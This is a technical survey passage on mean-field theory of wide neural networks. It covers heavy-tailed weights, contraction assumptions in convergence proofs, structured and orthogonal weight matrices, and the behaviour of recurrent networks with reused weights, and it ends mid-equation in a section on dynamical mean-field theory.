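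The other is the first hidden layer, which sums over the components of the input, whose number stays fixed as the network widens. If an input has one nonzero component and is scaled so that the first pre-activations have variance 1, the average of tanh² over the first hidden layer tends to about 0.39 with Gaussian weights. If the weights are instead +1 or −1 times a fixed scale, every pre-activation in that layer is 1 or −1, and the average is 0.58. The later layers follow the same recursion from different starting values. In the tanh example on the edge of chaos, such a difference fades within a few layers.

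### Weights with infinite variance

The central limit theorem fails if extreme weights are too common. If the probability that a weight exceeds x in absolute value falls like x^(−α) with α below 2, the variance is infinite and the largest of n weights is comparable to their sum. Dividing the sum by n^(1/α) instead of √n then gives an α-stable limit, whose characteristic function exp(−|st|^α), for some scale s, would be that of a Gaussian if α were 2.

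Neal had looked at such networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti treated deep networks with exactly stable weights in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020), and Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks*, extended the result to all symmetric weights with tails of this kind. For a bounded, continuous activation function, they prove that the neurons of a layer become independent α-stable variables whose scale obeys

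s(ℓ+1)^α = s_b^α + c_α E|φ(Y)|^α,

where Y is a pre-activation of layer ℓ, s_b is the scale of the biases and c_α is a constant. Much of mean-field theory therefore survives. Neurons still decouple, and one number still describes a layer for a single input, but that number is no longer a variance.

Weights with infinite variance can still give a Gaussian limit. If their tail falls like t⁻², the variance diverges only logarithmically, and Jung and colleagues' theorem gives this limit when the sum is divided by a factor of order √(n log n). The theorem also shows that finite variance is enough for symmetric weights and bounded activation functions, with no condition on higher moments.

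Heavy-tailed weights need not be independent. *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) obtains a limit that is Gaussian once a random positive factor in each layer is fixed, which makes computation with such networks practical. Heavy tails may also matter after training, since *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) cites evidence that gradient descent can produce them.

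In heavy-tailed networks, infinite-width theory can give the wrong phase diagram. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz, 2025) studies tanh networks without biases whose weights have scale g/n^(1/α). In the infinite-width theory, the zero state is unstable for every g above 0, so there is no ordered phase. If a small perturbation has components x_j, its scale in the next layer is g times the (1/α)-th power of the average of |x_j|^α. The zero state is unstable because the x_j are themselves α-stable, so |x_j|^α has infinite expectation.

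At finite width n, the average is finite and grows only like log n. Xie and colleagues calculate that the zero state is stable up to a critical value of g, which falls like (log n)^(−1/α). For α = 1, squaring the width halves this critical value. Their formula is exact for the linearised network with independently drawn weights in each layer, in the limit of infinite depth. In simulations at widths of 100 and 3,000, recurrent networks also had a sharp transition, at a point that varied between weight matrices but clustered around the predicted value. The infinite-width limit is mathematically correct for these networks, but it approximates them poorly at any realistic width.

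### How fast the activation function may grow

The activation φ cannot be allowed to grow arbitrarily fast. For example, if φ(x) = exp(x²), the expectation in the signal-size recursion is infinite when q ≥ 1/4. If φ grows at most polynomially and the weights are Gaussian, the expectation is always finite, because a Gaussian has finite moments of every order.

For other weights, how fast φ may grow depends on how many moments of the weights are finite. Controlling the fluctuations of a layer's covariance requires a finite fourth moment of the activations. If φ has bounded slope, this requires only a finite fourth moment of the pre-activations in every layer. If φ(x) = x³, it requires a finite 12th moment in the last hidden layer, a finite 36th in the layer before, and so on. This is why Hanin, who allows polynomial growth, assumes that all moments are finite, while Balasubramanian and Ross,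 who assume a bounded slope, need only slightly more than four moments.

Heavy-tailed weights require an even stricter condition on the activation. Jung and colleagues show that ReLU fails for weights with tails t^(−α) and α below 2. A term in the second layer contains the product of two such weights, whose tail is heavier by a factor of log t, so the sum divided by n^(1/α) does not converge. It does converge if the activation grows more slowly than linearly and the weights are exactly stable with the same α in every layer.

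The smoothness of the activation function matters less than its growth. For one input and the perceptron's step function, Celli obtains an error of order 1/n, given Gaussian weights and suitable variances, and this bound has no factor for depth. If the step is at zero, this is because a centred Gaussian pre-activation is positive with probability ½ whatever its variance, so each layer average is an average of n fair coin flips, unaffected by errors in earlier layers. However, the step function has no finite growth factor χ₁, because it separates nearby inputs that fall on opposite sides of the jump.

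### Convolutions, orthogonal matrices and Tensor Programs

Convolutional layers reuse weights across positions, but in practice they have many channels, which are parallel copies of the layer with their own filters. Each pre-activation sums over all channels of the previous layer, and the weights from different channels are independent. The argument for fully connected networks therefore still works if n is the number of channels and averages over neurons are replaced by averages over channels. The kernel is larger because it must also include covariances between positions.

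Greg Yang's Tensor Programs, a series of papers that began in 2019, turned this observation into a theorem about architectures in general. Yang writes a network as a list of instructions acting on vectors of length n. An instruction may multiply a vector by an n × n Gaussian matrix, form a linear combination of vectors, or apply a function to each coordinate. He proved that if a function of the vectors' coordinates does not grow too fast, its average over the coordinates converges to a Gaussian expectation as n grows. The covariance of the Gaussian can be computed instruction by instruction. In a convolutional network, each position corresponds to one vector and each offset within the filter has its own matrix. The theorem also covers recurrent networks and, with an additional instruction for averages, attention and normalisation layers. Golikov and Yang extended it to non-Gaussian weights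 in 2022.

Yang's theorem holds the list of instructions fixed while the width n grows, and it gives no rate of convergence. It therefore does not cover depths that increase with width. It also requires large matrices with independent entries.

Random orthogonal matrices violate that last condition, since their rows must be perpendicular, but a short argument covers them if each layer has a fresh one. Let X be the n × k matrix of activations for k inputs, and U a uniformly random orthogonal matrix. Then UX has the same distribution as

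G (GᵀG)^(−1/2) (XᵀX)^(1/2),

where G is an n × k matrix of independent standard Gaussians. For fixed k, GᵀG/n tends to the identity, so the layer approaches a Gaussian one and the same recursion follows at fixed depth. Orthogonal weights even remove some of the finite-width error. In a linear network with σ_w² = 1 and no biases, they preserve the signal size exactly at every width and depth, whereas Gaussian weights make it fluctuate.

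An earlier paper, *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2019), avoids the Gaussian process limit. It follows the moments of a signal, and of a small noise added to it, through fully connected or convolutional networks of finite width. Labatie writes the logarithm of each moment as a sum of one increment per layer and splits each increment into an expected part and a fluctuation. His main quantity is the normalised sensitivity, the factor by which the network has increased the root-mean-square ratio of noise to signal. In his leading-order formula for ReLU with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, this factor grows with depth. Either it explodes and the signal shrinks towards a single point, or its growth stalls, the signal collapses onto a line and each further layer acts almost linearly. He observed the collapse onto a line in simulations of 200 layers with 512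 channels each.

Labatie assumes little about the data, only that the input is not identically zero. The weights are still Gaussian, and most of the results are for ReLU. His approximation requires only that each layer be wide, regardless of the depth, because it concerns one layer's increment given the previous layers. But the sensitivity of the whole network is the product of these increments, so small errors can still build up.

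### Convolutions with one channel and Fourier-based matrices

The convolutions that D'Inverno and colleagues simulated have a single channel and a filter as wide as the layer, wrapped around at the ends. A layer of width n therefore has n random weights instead of n², and there are no channels to average over. Their other structured matrices alternate Fourier transforms with diagonal matrices of random phases. The activation function was erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. The phase maps were visibly different at width 20, but their boundaries converged as the width grew and nearly coincided at width and depth 1,000.

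D'Inverno and colleagues support the mean-field approximation by pointing out that each pre-activation is still Gaussian, being a linear combination of Gaussian weights. That is true of a convolution once the previous layer is fixed, but the recursion also needs averages over neurons to settle down, and here the neurons are correlated. If the previous layer has activations x_j, two neurons m positions apart have covariance

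(σ_w²/n) Σ_j x_j x_(j+m).

For erf and typical inputs, a rough calculation suggests that correlations between neurons stay small. Each layer multiplies a small correlation between two neurons by σ_w² (E[φ′(√q* Z)])² and adds noise of order 1/√n. This factor is at most 1 − σ_b²/q*, and it is about 0.84 in the tanh example on the edge of chaos. With a positive bias variance, the correlations therefore remain of order 1/√n and the layer averages converge. Along the edge of chaos, the factor approaches 1 as the bias variance goes to zero, which may be why the simulated boundaries differed slightly there.

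The calculation depends on erf being an odd function, which makes activations average to about zero. ReLU activations have a positive mean, and the convolution turns this mean into a random shift that is the same for every neuron. With σ_w² = 2, signal size 1 and no biases, the shift accounts for about 32 per cent of the variance of a pre-activation. The next layer's signal size then varies between networks with a standard deviation of about 45 per cent, however wide the layer is, so the mean-field recursion fails. The logistic function has the same problem because it is always positive, even though it is bounded. D'Inverno and colleagues report convergence for all bounded activation functions, but boundedness alone cannot be enough for single-channel convolutions. With many channels the problem disappears, because each channel has its own shift and the shifts average out.

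The nearest existing theorem comes from the study of approximate message passing, a family of iterative algorithms used in statistics. In *Universality of Approximate Message Passing with Semi-Random Matrices*, Dudeja, Lu and Sen (2022) study the iteration z(t+1) = M f(z(t)), where M = SΨS, Ψ is a fixed matrix and S is a diagonal matrix of random signs. All the randomness in an n × n matrix M can therefore come from n coin flips. Ψ must have small entries, a bounded norm, and rows that are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. Rotationally invariant matrices, whose distribution is unchanged by rotating the coordinates, are a special case. Dudeja, Lu and Sen prove that, for any fixed number of steps, the coordinates become jointly Gaussian across steps, with variances that follow the mean-field recursion for signal size in a network without biases.

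This shows that a layer does not need n² independent weights, but it does not cover the simulated networks. The iteration uses the same matrix at every step and has no biases. It follows a single starting vector, so it gives no correlation between two inputs and hence no growth factor. It also requires E[Z f(σZ)] = 0, where σ² is the current variance. For a smooth f, the average slope must therefore be zero, which rules out every increasing activation function, including tanh and erf. Subtracting the linear part of f meets the condition but changes the network. A single-channel Gaussian convolution also narrowly fails the condition on the norm, because its norm grows like √(log n).

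A theorem for the simulated networks would have to cover a new random structured matrix in each layer, two inputs, biases, and an odd activation function with a nonzero average slope. Drawing a new matrix for each layer should make the proof easier than in message passing, which reuses the same matrix. However, a theorem for fixed depth would still not cover the experiment, whose networks have as many layers as neurons per layer.

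## Why do the errors of successive layers force the standard proof to assume contraction?

If a layer can enlarge the errors from earlier layers, the total deviation from the mean-field prediction may grow exponentially with depth. Contraction prevents this. The standard proof needs contraction to give a useful bound at every depth, although convergence at a fixed depth does not depend on it.

### The theorem of Dong and colleagues

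The proof comes from reservoir computing, a method that feeds a time series into a recurrent network with fixed random weights and trains only a linear output. In the model of Dong and colleagues, the state x(t) of n neurons changes according to

x(t+1) = φ(W x(t) + V i(t)) / √n,

where i(t) is the current input and the entries of W have variance σ_w². (The factor 1/√n belongs to the state here, not to the weights, which makes no difference to the product.) Run two input series through the same network and call the states x and y. Their inner product is the average over neurons of the product of the two activations. Mean-field theory predicts that it follows

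k(t+1) = K(σ_w² k(t) + s(t)),

where s(t) is the scaled inner product of the two current inputs and the function K gives the expectation E[φ(u)φ(v)] for Gaussians u and v with the covariance in brackets.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- K is Lipschitz, so a change in its argument changes its value by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The network draws new weight matrices at every step, which makes a step equivalent to a layer.
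- The activation function never exceeds some constant A in absolute value.

Let Λ be the weight variance times the Lipschitz constant of K. Then, for any δ > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2(t+1)δ,

|⟨x(t+1), y(t+1)⟩ − k(t+1)| ≤ (1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λ^t) Θ,

Θ = 4A² ln(1/δ)/(3n) + 2A² √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The theorem holds for any value of Λ, so it does not assume contraction. D'Inverno and Dong (2024), in *Comparison of Reservoir Computing topologies using the Recurrent Kernel approach*, list different assumptions when they cite it: a Lipschitz activation function, a weight variance no larger than the inverse of the activation function's Lipschitz constant, and weights redrawn at every step. The second is the contraction condition, but it allows Λ = 1, where the bound already grows with depth.

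The theorem covers only kernels that depend on the two states through their inner product, and a companion theorem covers those that depend only on their distance. Neither covers common activation functions such as tanh and erf, for which K also depends on the sizes of the two signals. D'Inverno and Dong show that with Gaussian weights, the inner product and the two sizes always determine K. The same proof should therefore work if one tracks all three and defines Λ by their joint update.

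### How the proof works

If we hold the two states at step t fixed and draw new weights, the n products of activations are independent, and none exceeds A² in absolute value. Their average is therefore within Θ of its expected value with probability at least 1 − 2δ, by Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent variables is likely to be from its expectation.

That expected value is K evaluated at the network's own inner product from step t. The prediction evaluates K at k(t) instead. By the Lipschitz assumption, the two values differ by at most Λ times the error at step t. If e(t) is that error, then

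e(t+1) ≤ Θ + Λ e(t).

Applying this repeatedly from e(0) = 0 gives the geometric sum. The bound from Bernstein's inequality may fail at any of the t+1 steps, and a union bound adds up the probabilities of failure.

For example, with n = 10,000, A = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the error of one step is at most 0.107. Both the inner product and its prediction lie between −1 and 1, so an error bound above 2 holds trivially.

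| Steps | Bound for Λ = 0.5 | Bound for Λ = 1 | Bound for Λ = 2 | Allowed probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.000002 |
| 5 | 0.207 | 0.53 | 3.3 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.214 | 1.07 | 109 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 0.214 | 10.7 | about 10²⁹ | 0.0002 |

For Λ = 0.5, the bound stays below 0.22 at any depth. For Λ = 1, it grows linearly and passes 2 at step 19. For Λ = 2, it passes 2 at step 5 (t = 4).

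Even for Λ = 2, the bound at any fixed step goes to zero as n grows, so the theorem still proves convergence. However, reducing the bound to 0.1 after 20 steps takes a width of about 10¹⁶, which no one could build. Without contraction, the proof no longer gives a bound that holds uniformly over all steps. D'Inverno and colleagues write that convergence is not assured without a contractive assumption, but their reason, that the variance of the iterated random maps must tend to zero, applies only to unlimited depth. If depth grows with width, the bound with Λ = 2 allows one more step each time the width quadruples.

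### Which part of the growth is real

The values in the last column of the table also grow with depth. But to keep the total probability of failure at 1 per cent when n = 10,000, Θ has to rise only from about 0.100 for a thousand steps to 0.126 for a million.

For the error at one given step, a slightly different calculation avoids this growth altogether. The new noise has mean zero given the past, so its cross term with the inherited error vanishes, and the mean squares obey

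E[e(t+1)²] ≤ A⁴/n + Λ² E[e(t)²].

If Λ is below 1, the root-mean-square error is at most A²/√(n(1 − Λ²)) at every depth, or 0.0115 in the example with Λ = 0.5. If Λ = 1, the error grows like the square root of the number of steps and is at most 0.1 after 100 steps, whereas the theorem's bound is 10.7. A guarantee for all layers at once is a stronger requirement, because even very unlikely fluctuations eventually occur in an infinite sequence of independent layers.

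For Λ above 1, the mean-square bound still grows exponentially because it uses Λ, the largest slope of K anywhere, at every layer. For Gaussian u and v, the derivative of E[φ(u)φ(v)] with respect to their covariance is E[φ′(u)φ′(v)]. When the two signals coincide at the steady signal size, σ_w² times this derivative is the growth factor χ₁. Λ is therefore at least χ₁, so Λ < 1 is possible only in the ordered phase, where χ₁ < 1.

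For tanh, the slope in the inner product is at most σ_w², and it reaches that value only for signals near zero. Contraction therefore requires σ_w² < 1, which excludes the whole edge of chaos and part of the ordered phase. In the worked example with σ_b² = 0.09, the largest slope is about 1.95, but the slope at the steady state is exactly 1.

This restriction matters little for a reservoir. New inputs keep arriving and the state should stop depending on its initial value, so designers want stability, as D'Inverno and colleagues point out. A feedforward network receives its input only once, and if the network is contracting and very deep, its output barely depends on that input.

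### What the simulations show

Dong and colleagues fed 50 random time series into networks with the same weights and compared all pairs of final states with the recurrent kernel. With erf and with a sine–cosine pair as activation functions, the networks converged to the kernel even at a weight variance of 4. The mean squared error fell as 1/n, as the theorem would suggest. ReLU networks converged at variances of 0.25 and 1, but at 4 their error grew with the number of steps. All these networks reused their weights, which the theorem does not allow. In a separate test over ten steps, redrawing the weights made little difference. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) is a more recent attempt to prove such limits with reused weights and includes a test over five steps.

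D'Inverno and Dong mapped the error over a range of weight scales, with 1,000 neurons and ten steps. The standard networks converged over the whole range for erf and the sign function, and below a threshold weight scale for ReLU. They converged for the sign function even though no finite Λ exists for it, since its kernel has infinite slope where the two signals coincide. But the pairs in this experiment had independent inputs, and near correlation 0 the slope of the correlation map is only 2/π, about 0.64.

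When the recurrent weights were large and the input weights small, bounded activation functions did fail in some variants, such as leaky reservoirs, which keep part of the old state at each step. The prediction itself may be wrong, since the kernel formula for leaky reservoirs omits the products of old states with new activations.

*Lecture notes* (2026) points out that if an activation function saturates at ±1, the mean square of the activations cannot exceed 1, so the signal size cannot grow without limit. ReLU is unbounded, and without biases each layer multiplies the signal size by σ_w²/2 on average, which means it doubles at a weight variance of 4.

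Both simulation studies measured absolute errors, which makes ReLU look worse than it is. In a ReLU network without biases or further inputs, rescaling the weights rescales the signals but leaves the relative error unchanged. With new weights in each layer, the relative variance of the signal size after L layers is (1 + 5/n)^L − 1 at every weight variance. For n = 1,000 and ten layers, the relative standard deviation is about 23 per cent. The absolute error is then about 230 times the original signal size at σ_w² = 4, but less than a billionth of it at σ_w² = 0.25. The divergence that the simulations found at σ_w² = 4 is therefore largely the growth of the signal itself, and at a fixed number of steps the error still vanishes as the width grows.

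### Local stability instead of contraction

The errors of a bounded network can remain small at large weight variances if its correlations settle where the slope is below 1. Such a place exists throughout the chaotic phase. Hold the signal size at its steady value and expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution:

φ(√q* z) = Σ_k a_k He_k(z).

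For two standard Gaussians with correlation c, the expectation of He_k(z)He_k(z′) is k! c^k, and the mixed terms vanish. The correlation map is therefore a power series with no negative coefficients:

f(c) = [σ_b² + σ_w² Σ_k k! a_k² c^k] / q*.

This function is convex on [0, 1], and f(1) = 1. In the chaotic phase its slope at 1 exceeds 1, so the curve lies below the diagonal just to the left of 1. Since f(0) ≥ 0, the curve meets the diagonal at exactly one other point c*, where its slope is below 1. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) uses this expansion to prove that every nonlinear activation function has an attractive fixed point. *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same expansion to study convergence from distant starting points. Both results are about the infinite-width map.

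The expansion also helps in the ordered phase. The slope of f never exceeds χ₁, so once the signal size has settled, the correlation map contracts throughout that phase, not only where σ_w² < 1.

For erf at σ_w² = 4 without biases, the relevant numbers are easy to compute. The worst slope is about 5.1, and χ₁ is about 1.53, so nearby signals separate. But the steady signal size is about 2.51, and there an error in the signal size shrinks by a factor of 0.25 per layer. The stable correlation is c* = 0, where errors shrink by a factor of 0.85. Each layer adds noise of about 1/√n to the correlation, so to leading order its standard deviation levels off at

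1/√(n(1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 1.9/√n,

or about 0.06 for n = 1,000. Independent inputs at every step, as in the simulations, increase the signal size and reduce the slope at zero further.

An experiment by Dong and colleagues is consistent with this. At a weight variance of 2.25, two erf networks with the same weights and inputs but different starting states did not converge to the same trajectory. The recurrent kernel was much more stable than the networks. Without inputs, χ₁ at this variance is about 1.24, while the slope at correlation 0 is about 0.91. Individual states can therefore keep separating while the inner products between them settle.

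This suggests a way to repair the proof. Suppose the slope is at most s < 1 everywhere within distance r of the fixed point. If the error is at most r and the next layer adds noise of at most (1 − s)r, the error remains at most r. By Bernstein's inequality, the probability of larger noise falls exponentially with n. By a union bound, the network then stays near the fixed point with high probability for a number of layers exponential in n, far more than the n layers D'Inverno and colleagues used in their experiments. The fixed-depth theorems cover the first few layers, before the correlation comes close to c*.

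### What this argument lacks

A full proof would have to treat the signal sizes and the correlation together, and it would need usable constants. In the erf example at variance 4, with the signal size held fixed, the argument guarantees that the correlation stays within 0.65 of zero only if no layer adds noise of more than 0.069. At n = 10,000 the typical noise is 0.01, so noise above this limit is very rare. At n = 1,000 the typical noise is 0.03, and a few per cent of layers would exceed the limit. The argument then gives no useful guarantee, even though the correlation would still very rarely leave the range, since 0.65 is more than ten of its standard deviations. Leaving the range would usually do no harm, because the map pulls the correlation back towards zero. But at c = 1 the two signals are identical, and they stay identical in a network of any width.

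A bound for unlimited depth therefore has to control what happens after a rare fluctuation brings two signals close together. Each layer then multiplies their squared distance by a random factor. Whether they separate again depends on the average logarithm of that factor, which is smaller than the logarithm of its average.

*How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?* (2026) solves a related problem for compositional Gaussian processes, which behave like networks that alternate infinitely wide layers with layers of fixed width n. For a kernel of Gaussian shape with length scale r, its threshold is

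r_c = √2 exp(ψ(n/2)/2),

where ψ is the digamma function. Above the threshold, the network degenerates into a constant function as the depth grows. Below it, a non-trivial limit exists, and that limit is not Gaussian. A calculation with the mean squared distance would put the threshold at √n. For n = 2 the two values are 1.06 and 1.41, and for n = 100 they are 9.95 and 10. The proof controls the distance near zero with a drift condition, the kind of tool that the local argument lacks. But the rate of convergence to the limit is still open, and the paper names a rate that does not depend on the starting state as a natural next step.

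The repair weakens near the edge of chaos. If χ₁ = 1 + μ for a small μ, the quadratic expansion of the correlation map puts the stable dissimilarity 1 − c* at about μ/κ, where the map's slope is 1 − μ. With κ ≈ 0.233 and μ = 0.01, c* is about 0.957 and an error takes about 100 layers to fade. The noise in the dissimilarity is proportional to the dissimilarity, so its relative variance is of order 1/(nμ), and the local argument needs μ to be much larger than 1/n. Closer to the edge, the prediction itself can fail because finite width moves the boundary. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, Caesar puts the typical network's boundary about 8/n higher in weight variance than the infinite-width boundary.

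Without biases, the signal size itself can go to zero, a case that *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) treats as a separate phase. The correlation is then a ratio of two vanishing numbers, so small absolute errors in them do not guarantee a small error in the correlation.

### Bounds that already hold at every depth

For one input, a uniform bound follows from a result by Celli. It requires a bounded activation function of bounded slope, weights with a finite sixth moment and a positive bias variance. Apart from constants, the distance between the output's distribution and its Gaussian limit is at most

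√( (1/n) Σ_ℓ ρ^(L−ℓ) ), with ρ = 6σ_w²/(πσ_b²).

If ρ is below 1, the sum stays bounded at every depth, although Celli concludes only that the distance vanishes when L/n does. The exact formula for ρ is doubtful because the inequalities before it appear to give σ_w⁴ instead of σ_w², and an additional factor for the slope of φ². With either formula, the bound is uniform in depth if the biases are large enough compared with the weights. For the tanh example on the edge of chaos, the published formula gives a ρ of about 41, far above 1. The theorem also covers only one input, so it does not describe correlations between inputs, and therefore does not describe the two phases.

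Without boundedness, passing errors back through the layers can require strong moment assumptions and limit the depth, as in Celli's general theorem. Each step of that proof doubles the order of the moment it needs, so ten hidden layers require the weights to have a finite moment of order 10,240. The constants also accumulate, which is why the theorem allows the depth to grow only like the cube root of log n.

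The closest result for several inputs concerns networks with batch normalisation, an operation that shifts and rescales each neuron's values across a batch of inputs to mean 0 and variance 1. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2022), in *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width*, compare the matrix of inner products for a batch of m inputs with its stable mean-field value. Apart from constants and a logarithm, they bound the relative deviation with high probability by

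e^(−αL/2) + m/√n.

The first term shrinks with depth, and the second does not depend on depth. The theorem covers ReLU, tanh and several other activation functions, but it assumes geometric ergodicity, which means that from every starting point, the distance between the hidden layer's distribution and a unique limiting distribution is multiplied by at most 1 − α at each layer. This assumption replaces contraction of the kernel with contraction of probability distributions. One layer moves the mean-field distribution by order m²/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and summing the geometric series multiplies this by 1/α.

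Joudaki and colleagues conjecture this property but do not prove it. Taken literally, it cannot hold for every batch. If two of three inputs are almost identical, a smooth network needs many layers to separate them, and the number of layers grows without limit as the inputs get closer. No single α can then work for all batches, so a complete theorem would need a rate that depends on how distinct the inputs are. It would also have to show that α does not shrink as n grows.

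Their simulations support the conclusion for ordinary batches. In linear networks of width 1,000 without normalisation, the deviation grew exponentially with depth. With batch normalisation it levelled off, and its average between layers 40 and 600 was close to 2m/√n. An earlier paper by Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach proves that it levels off for linear activations, without the extra assumption. No theorem published by December 2026 appears to uniformly bound the correlations of several inputs in nonlinear networks without normalisation, except in the contracting case.

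## What changes when the same weights are used at every step?

Reusing the weights changes very little over a fixed number of steps. A wide recurrent network with independent Gaussian weights follows the same recursions for signal size and correlation as a feedforward network. The difference is large over long times. A linear recurrent network of width n departs from the infinite-width prediction after about √n steps, rather than the roughly n steps it takes when each step has its own weights.

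### Why the steps are no longer independent

Without external inputs, a recurrent network computes

z(t+1) = W φ(z(t)) + b,

with the same W and b at every step. The usual derivation holds φ(z(t)) fixed and treats W as new randomness. That is legitimate if the network draws new weights at each step, as the reservoir theorem of the previous section assumes. Here z(t) already depends on W, and the state could line up with a direction that W stretches.

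This dependence can matter even at infinite width. *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) discusses iterative soft thresholding, an algorithm that recovers a sparse signal by multiplying alternately by a random matrix and its transpose. If each iteration used a new matrix, a recursion like the mean-field one would predict the error. When every iteration uses the same matrix, the recursion gives wrong values however large the matrix is.

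The cause is an echo, which is easiest to see for symmetric weights, W_ij = W_ji, of variance 1/n. Neuron i has activation x_i, which adds W_ji x_i to the pre-activation of neuron j and so changes j's activation by about φ′(z_j) W_ji x_i. At the next step, neuron i receives W_ij times this change. Over all j, the echo adds up to

x_i Σ_j W_ij² φ′(z_j) ≈ x_i E[φ′(z)],

which does not shrink as n grows, because the squares all have the same sign. If W_ij and W_ji are independent, the sum contains products W_ij W_ji of random sign instead, and it is only of order 1/√n.

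Approximate message passing, the family of algorithms that Bayati and Montanari analyse, subtracts the echo at every step. Physicists call the subtracted quantity the Onsager term, and *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* (2021) describes it as a debiasing correction. The theorem of Dudeja, Lu and Sen requires the average slope of the nonlinearity to be zero because there is then no echo to subtract.

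In ordinary recurrent networks, W_ij and W_ji are drawn independently, so the forward pass needs no correction. The echo can reappear when a computation also uses the transposed matrix, as computing gradients does.

### Conditioning on the past

The mathematician Erwin Bolthausen found a way to make this rigorous while studying spin glasses (models of disordered magnets). He worked out the distribution of the matrix given the states so far, rather than trying to describe how the state depends on the matrix.

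Write x(s) = φ(z(s)) and leave out the biases. After t steps, all we know about W is the products Wx(0), …, Wx(t−1), which are the pre-activations z(1), …, z(t). Split the current state into a combination of earlier states and a remainder r perpendicular to all of them:

x(t) = Σ_s α_s x(s) + r.

Applying W gives

z(t+1) = Σ_s α_s z(s+1) + W r.

The sum is already known. Because W is Gaussian, its action on directions perpendicular to the earlier states is independent of everything observed so far. Given the past, Wr is therefore exactly Gaussian, with independent entries of variance σ_w²|r|²/n, as it would be if W were redrawn at this step.

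By induction, the pre-activations at different steps become jointly Gaussian as n grows, and the covariance between steps t+1 and s+1 is

σ_w² · (1/n) Σ_i x_i(t) x_i(s),

plus σ_b² if the network reuses its biases. For s = t, this is the familiar recursion for signal size. The same argument works for two inputs if one conditions on both trajectories, and it gives the familiar recursion for their correlation. The only new quantities are the correlations between different steps. Even these vanish at infinite width if there are no biases, the activation function is odd and the starting state is independent of W.

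*Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) also obtains the Gaussian process limit for LSTMs and GRUs, two common designs that use gates to control what the network remembers.

With symmetric weights, the conditional distribution of W also has a non-Gaussian part that does not vanish at large n. This part is the echo, and the Onsager term cancels it.

The proofs fix the number of steps before letting n grow. The coefficients α_s depend on the inner products of all earlier states, so errors in those inner products enter every later step. The coefficients are very sensitive to these errors when two earlier states are almost parallel. Each step also uses up one of the n available directions, so once the network has passed through n linearly independent states, its trajectory determines W completely and no randomness remains for the next step. The prediction may still be accurate then, but this argument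 can no longer prove it.

*Dimension-Free Bounds for Generalized First-Order Methods via Gaussian Coupling* (Reeves, 2025) couples the iteration at finite size to a conditionally Gaussian process and bounds the distance between them. The bounds do not depend on the dimension, and a matching lower bound shows that they are sharp. They apply to Gaussian matrices and to nonlinearities that may depend on all previous iterates.

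### Why linear recurrences fail after about √n steps

The splitting of x(t) suggests how long the infinite-width description can last. For a linear network with σ_w² = 1 and no biases, mean-field theory predicts that the normalised inner product of x(t) with an earlier state x(s) is zero. In a finite network, the inner product of x(t+1) with x(s+1) is roughly that of x(t) with x(s) plus a random error of variance about 1/n, so the variance for x(t) and x(s) grows to about s/n. Summing this variance over all earlier states gives t²/(2n), which is roughly the share of x(t) that lies in directions W has already acted on. That share is no longer small when t is of order √n.

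Seleznova proves that this is the right scale for complex Gaussian weights. She gives an exact formula for the mean signal size after k steps, relative to its initial value:

Q(k) = n/((k+1)(k+2)) · [Π_j (1 + j/n) − Π_j (1 − j/n)],

where j runs from 0 to k+1. The proof expands the average into a sum over permutations, one for each way of pairing the k copies of W with their conjugates, and then counts cycles. If k = c√n and n grows, Q(k) tends to (2/c²) sinh(c²/2). If new weights are drawn at each step, the mean stays at 1 for any number of steps.

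For n = 10,000, where √n is 100, the exact formula gives:

| Steps | Mean signal size with reused weights | With new weights at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 200 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 300 | 9.90 | 1 |
| 400 | 177 | 1 |

The prediction is still within about 4 per cent at √n steps, but it is off by almost a factor of two at 2√n steps and by a factor of ten at 3√n. For n = 1,000, 2√n and 3√n are about 63 and 95 steps. The values are means over random matrices, and at later steps a few matrices with unusually strong growth may dominate them, so they don't show how a typical network behaves.

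Gradients sent back through the steps follow the same formula. If the network also receives a new input at every step, the growth is slower at first, because recent inputs have passed through W only a few times. At n = 10,000 and 300 steps, the mean signal size is a little more than twice the infinite-width value of 301.

For real Gaussian weights, Seleznova proves only that the mean signal size is at least as large as in the complex case, and in her simulations it is larger. Signal size also grew rapidly in simulations of recurrent ReLU networks, faster than in linear ones, while it stayed close to 1 in the corresponding feedforward networks. No theorem covers these nonlinear recurrent networks.

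Some current models for long sequences use linear recurrences, and their designers had already run into the problem. Seleznova cites one group that multiplies the eigenvalues of W by roughly 0.8 and another that lowers the variance until the model stops exploding. Infinite-width theory predicts a stable signal at σ_w² = 1, which would make both adjustments unnecessary.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

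Physicists arrived at the infinite-width description of recurrent networks by another route. In 1988, Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied a network in continuous time,

dz_i/dt = −z_i + Σ_j W_ij φ(z_j),

with φ = tanh, independent weights of variance σ_w²/n and no biases. Dynamical mean-field theory replaces the sum over j with a Gaussian process η(t) that has the same statistics for every neuron. Its covariance between times t and s is σ_w² E[φ(z(t))φ(z(s))]. The theory is self-consistent in the sense that η drives z, while the statistics of z determine those of η.

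Once the network has settled into a steady state, the autocorrelation Δ(τ) = E[z(t)z(t+τ)] depends only on the time difference τ, and it satisfies

Δ″(τ) = Δ(τ) − σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)],

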